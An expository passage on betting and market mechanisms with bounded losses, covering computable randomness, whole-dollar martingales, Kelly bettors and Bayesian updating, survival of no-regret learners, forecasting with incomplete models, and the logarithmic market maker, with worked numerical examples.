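Computer scientists use the same kind of bettor to define when a single endless sequence of 0s and 1s is random. A sequence is computably random if no computable bettor that starts with a fixed amount and never goes into debt can make unlimited money betting on its digits at even odds. If bettors could borrow without limit, no sequence would be random, because for any sequence, some bettor could make unlimited money by doubling its bet after each loss.

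*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) connects this definition to trading a stock that rises or falls by a fixed percentage each day. Computable traders who can lose at most C dollars correspond exactly to computable bettors who start with C dollars and never go into debt.

Betting can detect patterns that simpler tests miss. In the long run, the digits of 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, contain every block of digits as often as random digits would. But a bettor who knows the rule can stake all its money on each digit and, at fair odds, multiply it by ten every time. With this strategy, a single mistake would leave the bettor with nothing.

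No computable bettor can exploit every computable pattern. Svozil shows how to build a price history that defeats any given trading program. Suppose a program holds one share on the first day, is short one share on the second and then holds nothing. The price starts at 100 and moves by 10% a day. It first falls to 90, so the program loses 10, and then rises to 99, so the program loses another 9. Anyone can calculate these prices in advance by running the program, and a different trader who knows them can profit from every move.

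Martin-Löf randomness is a stricter definition that also allows bettors whose capital a program can only approximate from below, with no general way to tell how close the approximation is. One universal bettor of this kind makes unlimited money on every sequence that is not Martin-Löf random. However, approximating its capital is not enough to calculate its next bet, so it doesn't provide a usable trading strategy.

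### Minimum and maximum bets

These definitions let a bettor stake any amount it can afford, however small. *How powerful are integer-valued martingales?* (Bienvenu, Stephan and Teutsch, 2010) studies bettors who can stake only whole dollars.

An opponent who chooses the tosses can always make such a bettor stop betting for good. Suppose the bettor has $5. If some series of tosses would leave it with less, the opponent chooses that series. The bettor loses at least $1 each time, so this can happen at most five times. After that, no series of tosses can reduce the bettor's capital, which means it has stopped betting, since any bet might lose.

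A bettor who always stakes half its capital on heads never reaches such a point. However little money it has left, a long enough run of heads will make it rich.

Because of this difference, there are obvious patterns that no computable whole-dollar bettor can exploit. We can construct one by listing all these bettors and taking them in turn. For each bettor, we choose tosses that ensure it can never make unlimited money, then add heads until 99% of all the tosses so far are heads, so the proportion of heads keeps returning to 99%. The skeptic who proved the law of large numbers would get rich on this sequence by betting fractions of a cent. Bienvenu and colleagues show that, in a topological sense, most sequences violate the law of large numbers in a way that no computable whole-dollar bettor can exploit.

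In *Effective Martingales with Restricted Wagers*, Peretz (2013) gives an example in which a casino chooses the results of coin tosses. One gambler enters with 2 cents and always bets on heads, staking half of whatever she has beyond a whole number of dollars. All the other gamblers bet whole dollars. The casino defeats one of them permanently, then tosses heads until the first gambler has gained at least a dollar. Ten heads in a row would take her from 2 cents to $1.15. She never risks the dollars she has already won, so she keeps them while the casino defeats the next gambler. She is the only gambler whose winnings grow without limit.

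A minimum bet of $1 causes the same problem even if bettors can stake any larger amount, such as $1.50. They still lose at least $1 on each losing bet, so an opponent can defeat them permanently. But Peretz shows that they can beat some sequences that defeat all bettors restricted to whole dollars.

A maximum bet does much less harm. Peretz proves that if any bettor makes unlimited money on a sequence, so does one that never stakes more than $1. The new bettor stakes the same fraction of $1 as the original stakes of its capital. For example, if the original stakes a fifth of its capital, the new bettor stakes 20 cents. If both start with the same amount and the original never has less than $1, the new bettor has at least 1 + ln(M) dollars whenever the original has M dollars.

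The trader that turned $1 into more than $500 million could also adapt to this cap by setting aside a second dollar, so that its total never fell below $1, and then using the capped version of its strategy. It would have at least $21 after the same 1,000 tosses. The cap greatly slows its gains but doesn't prevent it from finding the error.

Traders in logical induction can buy any fraction of a share. The trader that staked a tenth of its wealth on each sentence needed this, because long losing streaks could leave it with far less than a cent.

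### Kelly bettors and Bayes' rule

A Kelly bettor divides all its wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. This maximizes its expected growth rate, as the growth-optimal portfolio does. If shares in heads and tails both cost 50 cents, putting 60% of its money on heads and 40% on tails has the same effect as betting a fifth of its money on heads and keeping the rest.

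*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) describes a market in which such bettors trade with each other. In each round, exactly one outcome happens, and a share in it pays $1. There is one share in each outcome, so its price equals the total the bettors spend on that outcome. The bettors have $1 between them, so if they are all Kelly bettors, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

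Suppose A has 60% of the wealth and gives rain a probability of 0.8, while B has 40% and gives it 0.3. A share that pays $1 if it rains then costs 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60 cents.

| Bettor | Belief in rain | Share of wealth before | Share of wealth after rain | Share of wealth after no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| B | 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 70% |

The table follows from the rule

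new share of wealth = old share of wealth × (bettor's probability for the actual outcome) / (price of the actual outcome).

Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis in the same way. The bettor's share of wealth corresponds to the hypothesis's probability, and the price corresponds to the overall probability of the observation.

This rule limits how much worse the market's predictions can be than those of any one bettor. Suppose a bettor starts with a share w of the wealth. It assigns probabilities a_1, …, a_T to the outcomes that actually happen over T rounds, and the market prices those outcomes at p_1, …, p_T. The bettor's final share is

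w × (a_1 × … × a_T)/(p_1 × … × p_T).

This can't be more than 1, because no bettor can own more than all the wealth. Taking logarithms gives

(ln a_1 + … + ln a_T) − (ln p_1 + … + ln p_T) ≤ ln(1/w).

The left side is the market's regret, which measures how much better the bettor predicted the outcomes than the market did. For a bettor that starts with 1% of the wealth, the regret is at most ln(100), or about 4.6, however long the market runs. Over 1,000 rounds, it averages at most about 0.0046 per round.

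Suppose this bettor knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and everyone else believes it is fair. After 230 tosses with 138 heads, the bettor owns about half the wealth and the price of heads is 55 cents. After 460 tosses with 276 heads, the bettor owns 99% and the price is 59.9 cents.

This bound depends on the ban on debt. If the other bettors could owe $9 in total, one bettor could own $10 in a market with only $1 in it, and the bound would rise from ln(100) to ln(1,000), or about 6.9. If their debts had no limit, there would be no bound.

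A market can include infinitely many bettors if bettor k starts with a 1/2^k share of the total wealth. The market's regret relative to bettor k is then at most k × ln(2), which is about 6.9 for the tenth bettor.

A bettor that stakes everything and loses can never recover. Each later round multiplies its share of the wealth, which is now zero, so the share stays at zero and the bettor's later predictions have no effect on the market, even if they are all right. Suppose a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and a bettor puts all its money on heads every day. It is usually right, but its chance of surviving 500 tosses is about 0.7%. Easley and colleagues therefore consider only learners that keep some money on every possible outcome. The regret bound also gives no guarantee for an all-or-nothing bettor, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

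### Low regret can still end in ruin

In the market of Easley and colleagues, a learner's regret is how far its wealth growth falls short of that of the fixed division of wealth that would have grown fastest in hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero.

That isn't enough to survive among better learners. If two bettors start with equal wealth, then after any number of rounds

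ln(A's wealth / B's wealth) = B's regret − A's regret.

Suppose A's regret after T rounds exceeds B's by ln(T). After 1 million rounds, the difference averages only 0.000014 per round, but A has one millionth as much money as B. Easley and colleagues say a bettor survives if its share of the wealth stays above some positive number in the long run, and they prove that this happens exactly when its total regret stays within a constant of every rival's.

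The best general guarantees for no-regret learners in this market allow regret to grow like ln(T). A Bayesian who chooses among a finite list of models has constant expected regret if one of them is correct. A no-regret learner whose regret does grow like ln(T) therefore goes broke when competing against such a Bayesian. So does a Bayesian who considers a continuous range of models, because that learner takes longer to settle on the right one.

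In this case, prices don't get worse when a no-regret learner is ruined, because its wealth goes to a bettor with more accurate predictions. But the Bayesian's finite list of models is a weakness if the truth isn't on it. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a Bayesian considers only 50% and 70%. In the long run it settles on 50%, which fits the tosses slightly better. Its wealth relative to that of a bettor who uses 60% then shrinks by a factor of about 556 million every 1,000 tosses. Easley and colleagues prove that any no-regret learner will drive such a Bayesian out of the market. Tiny random errors in updating can also ruin a Bayesian whose list contains the truth.

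A Bayesian is also slow to adapt when the coin changes. Suppose it considers two models, one with a 60% chance of heads and one with 40%, and the coin lands heads 600 times in the first 1,000 tosses. If the chance of heads then drops to 40%, the Bayesian typically needs another 1,000 tosses before it considers the two models equally likely again. The 40% model, which is now correct, is like a bettor who has lost almost all their money and has to win it back.

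To avoid this delay, Easley and colleagues propose an update that keeps every model's weight from becoming too small. The resulting learner still has constant regret if the coin never changes, and its regret grows only logarithmically if the coin does change. They also propose a learner that follows the Bayesian learner until the Bayesian falls too far behind a no-regret learner running in parallel.

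### Gamblers who know part of a pattern

A Bayesian learner has to assign a probability to every possible observation, even if it understands only part of what it observes. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the methods of logical induction to learn partial patterns, such as a sequence in which every second digit repeats the one before it while the other digits follow no known rule.

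After each observation, Kosoy's forecaster assigns probabilities to all possible futures, and gamblers can bet at the prices these probabilities imply. At each step, Kosoy calculates the lowest and highest totals a gambler could have across every way the observations could continue. The forecaster meets the criterion if, on every sequence of observations, any gambler whose lowest total never falls below some fixed number also has a highest total that stays below some fixed number. A gambler whose possible debt is limited therefore can't make an infinite profit.

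Kosoy proves that some forecaster meets this criterion for any list of gamblers. As in logical induction, the proof combines copies of each gambler with different budgets, weighted so that together they can lose at most π⁴/36, or about $2.71. The gamblers can use unlimited computing time, and the proof doesn't give a practical way to calculate the forecasts.

In the example, suppose the forecaster gives only a 70% chance that the next digit will repeat the last one, when it is certain to do so. A gambler can buy a share in the repetition at 70 cents and gain 30 cents without having to predict the other digits. To limit its losses, it makes a new bet only if the difference between its highest and lowest possible totals is at most $1. The gambler resembles the trader in logical induction that never holds more than one share in open positions.

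Kosoy also requires each bet to have an expected profit of at least some fixed fraction of the amount at risk. With probability one, the expected profits available to such a gambler then add up to a finite amount, so the forecasting errors it bets on shrink to zero. The forecaster therefore learns every partial pattern on its list that is true of the sequence. In the example, it also becomes nearly certain that the repetition will continue for any fixed number of digits.

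### Hypotheses that bid for control

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* applies a similar idea to decisions. In each round, a learner chooses one of several options, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between zero and $1. Its hypotheses also recommend options and promise rewards. The learner has to meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
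2. If a hypothesis promises more than the learner's own estimate infinitely often, the learner must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations. In the rounds when the learner rejects it, the hypothesis's record, meaning its total rewards minus its total promises in the tests so far, must fall toward minus infinity.

The learner can therefore ignore an attractive promise only if the hypothesis has repeatedly failed to keep its promises.

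Suppose one option pays 40 cents and the other pays $1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the second option and promises 49 cents. If the digits look random to the learner, this hypothesis earns about 50 cents per test, so the learner can't keep rejecting it. The learner's estimate must eventually be at least 49 cents. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, the learner has to choose the second option nearly all the time. In general, if an efficient hypothesis can identify an option that is sure to pay at least a certain amount, the learner's average reward eventually reaches that amount.

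The conditions don't require low regret, because another program may be able to predict the learner. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if the learner's program chooses the first option and nothing otherwise. A learner that meets the two conditions takes the 50 cents nearly every time. Each time, it seems to have missed a dollar, but it would have received nothing if it had chosen the other option.

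The auction mentioned earlier limits losses by having each hypothesis bid the reward it promises or all the money it has, whichever is less, so no hypothesis can go into debt. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises 60 cents, bids that amount and delivers 50 loses 10 cents.

Unlike a trader whose budget has run out, a bankrupt hypothesis can try again, because it receives a new allowance every round. In round n, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n × i²) dollars. Its allowances add up to infinity, so it can lose an unlimited amount. The combined allowance of all the hypotheses shrinks toward zero from round to round, and the total given out so far limits the learner's total overestimation so far.

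A logical inductor couldn't allow this, because the losses of bad traders could again pay for the endless gains of good ones. The decision learner can tolerate the allowances because it only has to be accurate on average, so its total error can grow without limit.

The size of the allowance determines how soon a hypothesis gets another chance. The second row of the table shows a larger allowance that also meets the theory's requirements.

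| Allowance for hypothesis i in round n | Round by which the tenth hypothesis has received $1 | Largest average overestimation over 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) dollars | About 10^43 | 0.0024 cents |
| 1/(√n × i²) dollars | About 2,600 | 0.33 cents |

With the smaller allowance, a hypothesis that goes broke early may have to wait extremely long before it can back a large promise. The larger allowance makes that wait much shorter, but the learner may lose more by following bad advice.

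Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe auctions of this kind for learners that take a series of actions. The highest bidder pays the previous winner for the right to act, collects any reward and then receives the next winner's bid. A bidder whose action leads to a reward only later could therefore recover its money by selling the right to act in a promising situation, but only if later bidders can recognize that the situation is promising and can afford the price. As in the other auction, bidders can't bid more than they have, and new ones start with an allowance.

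### Limiting the market maker's losses

A market maker sets prices and trades with anyone. Instead of limiting what traders can lose, it can limit what it can lose itself. The economist Robin Hanson designed the usual method, the logarithmic market maker. Suppose a market has n possible outcomes, and traders have bought q_i shares in outcome i. The market maker calculates

C = b × ln(e^(q_1/b) + … + e^(q_n/b)),

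where b is a fixed number of dollars, and charges each trader the increase in C that their purchase causes. The price of outcome i is e^(q_i/b) divided by the sum in the brackets. As traders buy more shares in an outcome, its price rises.

At first, nobody owns any shares, every outcome costs 1/n dollars and C is b × ln(n). If outcome i happens, the market maker owes q_i dollars and has collected C − b × ln(n). C is always at least q_i, because the sum in the brackets includes e^(q_i/b). The market maker can therefore lose at most

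b × ln(n).

If b is $100, the market maker's worst loss is $69.31 with two outcomes and $460.52 with 100 outcomes. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (Nueve and Waggoner, 2025) uses a more general bound from earlier work that covers many other cost formulas. It also proves that such a market maker's worst loss corresponds exactly to the regret of a standard learning algorithm, Follow-The-Regularized-Leader, if one treats past trades as data.

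In return for this possible loss, traders can always buy or sell, even if nobody else wants to trade. Galanis (2026) points out in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* that such a market also doesn't need uninformed traders to keep it going. The market maker pays for information instead. A trader who moves the price of the actual outcome from p to p′ gains b × ln(p′/p) dollars. If b is $100, a trader can raise a price from 50 to 99 cents by buying about 460 shares for $391, and gains $68.31 if the outcome happens.

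A smaller b makes the market cheaper to run but gives traders less reason to correct it. If b is $10, the market maker can lose at most $6.93, and the same correction earns only $6.83. The limit applies to each market separately, so a sponsor of 1,000 yes-or-no markets with b at $100 could lose more than $69,000.

The rising price also protects the market maker from doubling strategies, even if traders have unlimited credit elsewhere. Suppose the market maker opens a new market on each toss of a fair coin, at a price of 50 cents, with b at $100. A trader can't gain more than $69.31 on any toss, however much it stakes, so once it has lost more than that, a single win can't recover its losses.

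More careful strategies don't work either. Suppose b is $100 and a trader raises the price of heads from 50 to 60 cents. It gains $18.23 on heads and loses $22.31 on tails, so e^(gain/b) is 1.2 on heads and 0.8 on tails. These average exactly 1, as they would for any other price the trader moved to. So if G is the trader's total gain, e^(G/b) behaves like the capital of a bettor who starts with $1 in a fair game and never goes into debt. By Ville's inequality, the trader's chance of ever being x dollars ahead is at most e^(−x/b). With b at $100, its chance of ever making $1,000 is less than 1 in 22,000.

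A trader can still profit from a real error in the price. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the price starts at 50 cents each day, a trader who raises it to 60 cents gains about $2 a day on average. Bets with the logarithmic market maker can therefore distinguish correct prices from incorrect ones without a limit on traders' losses. This is possible because the market maker doesn't sell unlimited shares at a single price, whereas a reasoner in a Dutch book argument must.

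Nueve and Waggoner propose a market maker that charges more than the logarithmic one and so loses no more than it does on the same trades. For ten shares at a starting price of 50 cents, with b at $100, it charges $5.50 instead of $5.12. A trader no longer has a reason to move the price all the way to its belief in one purchase, but a series of purchases gradually brings the price there. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) let b change as traders submit evidence about a question, and prove that the market maker's loss is still limited.

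A market maker's limited loss doesn't guarantee that prices will reflect what traders know. Galanis ran 1,772 markets in which three AI agents received private information and traded with a logarithmic market maker. Their combined information was always enough to determine the answer. The median final price of the correct answer was close to $1 in the two easiest kinds of problem, 73 cents in a harder kind, and 50 cents in the hardest, where the agents had to reason about what the others knew about each other. In April 2026, newer models did better on the three easier kinds but still failed on the hardest.
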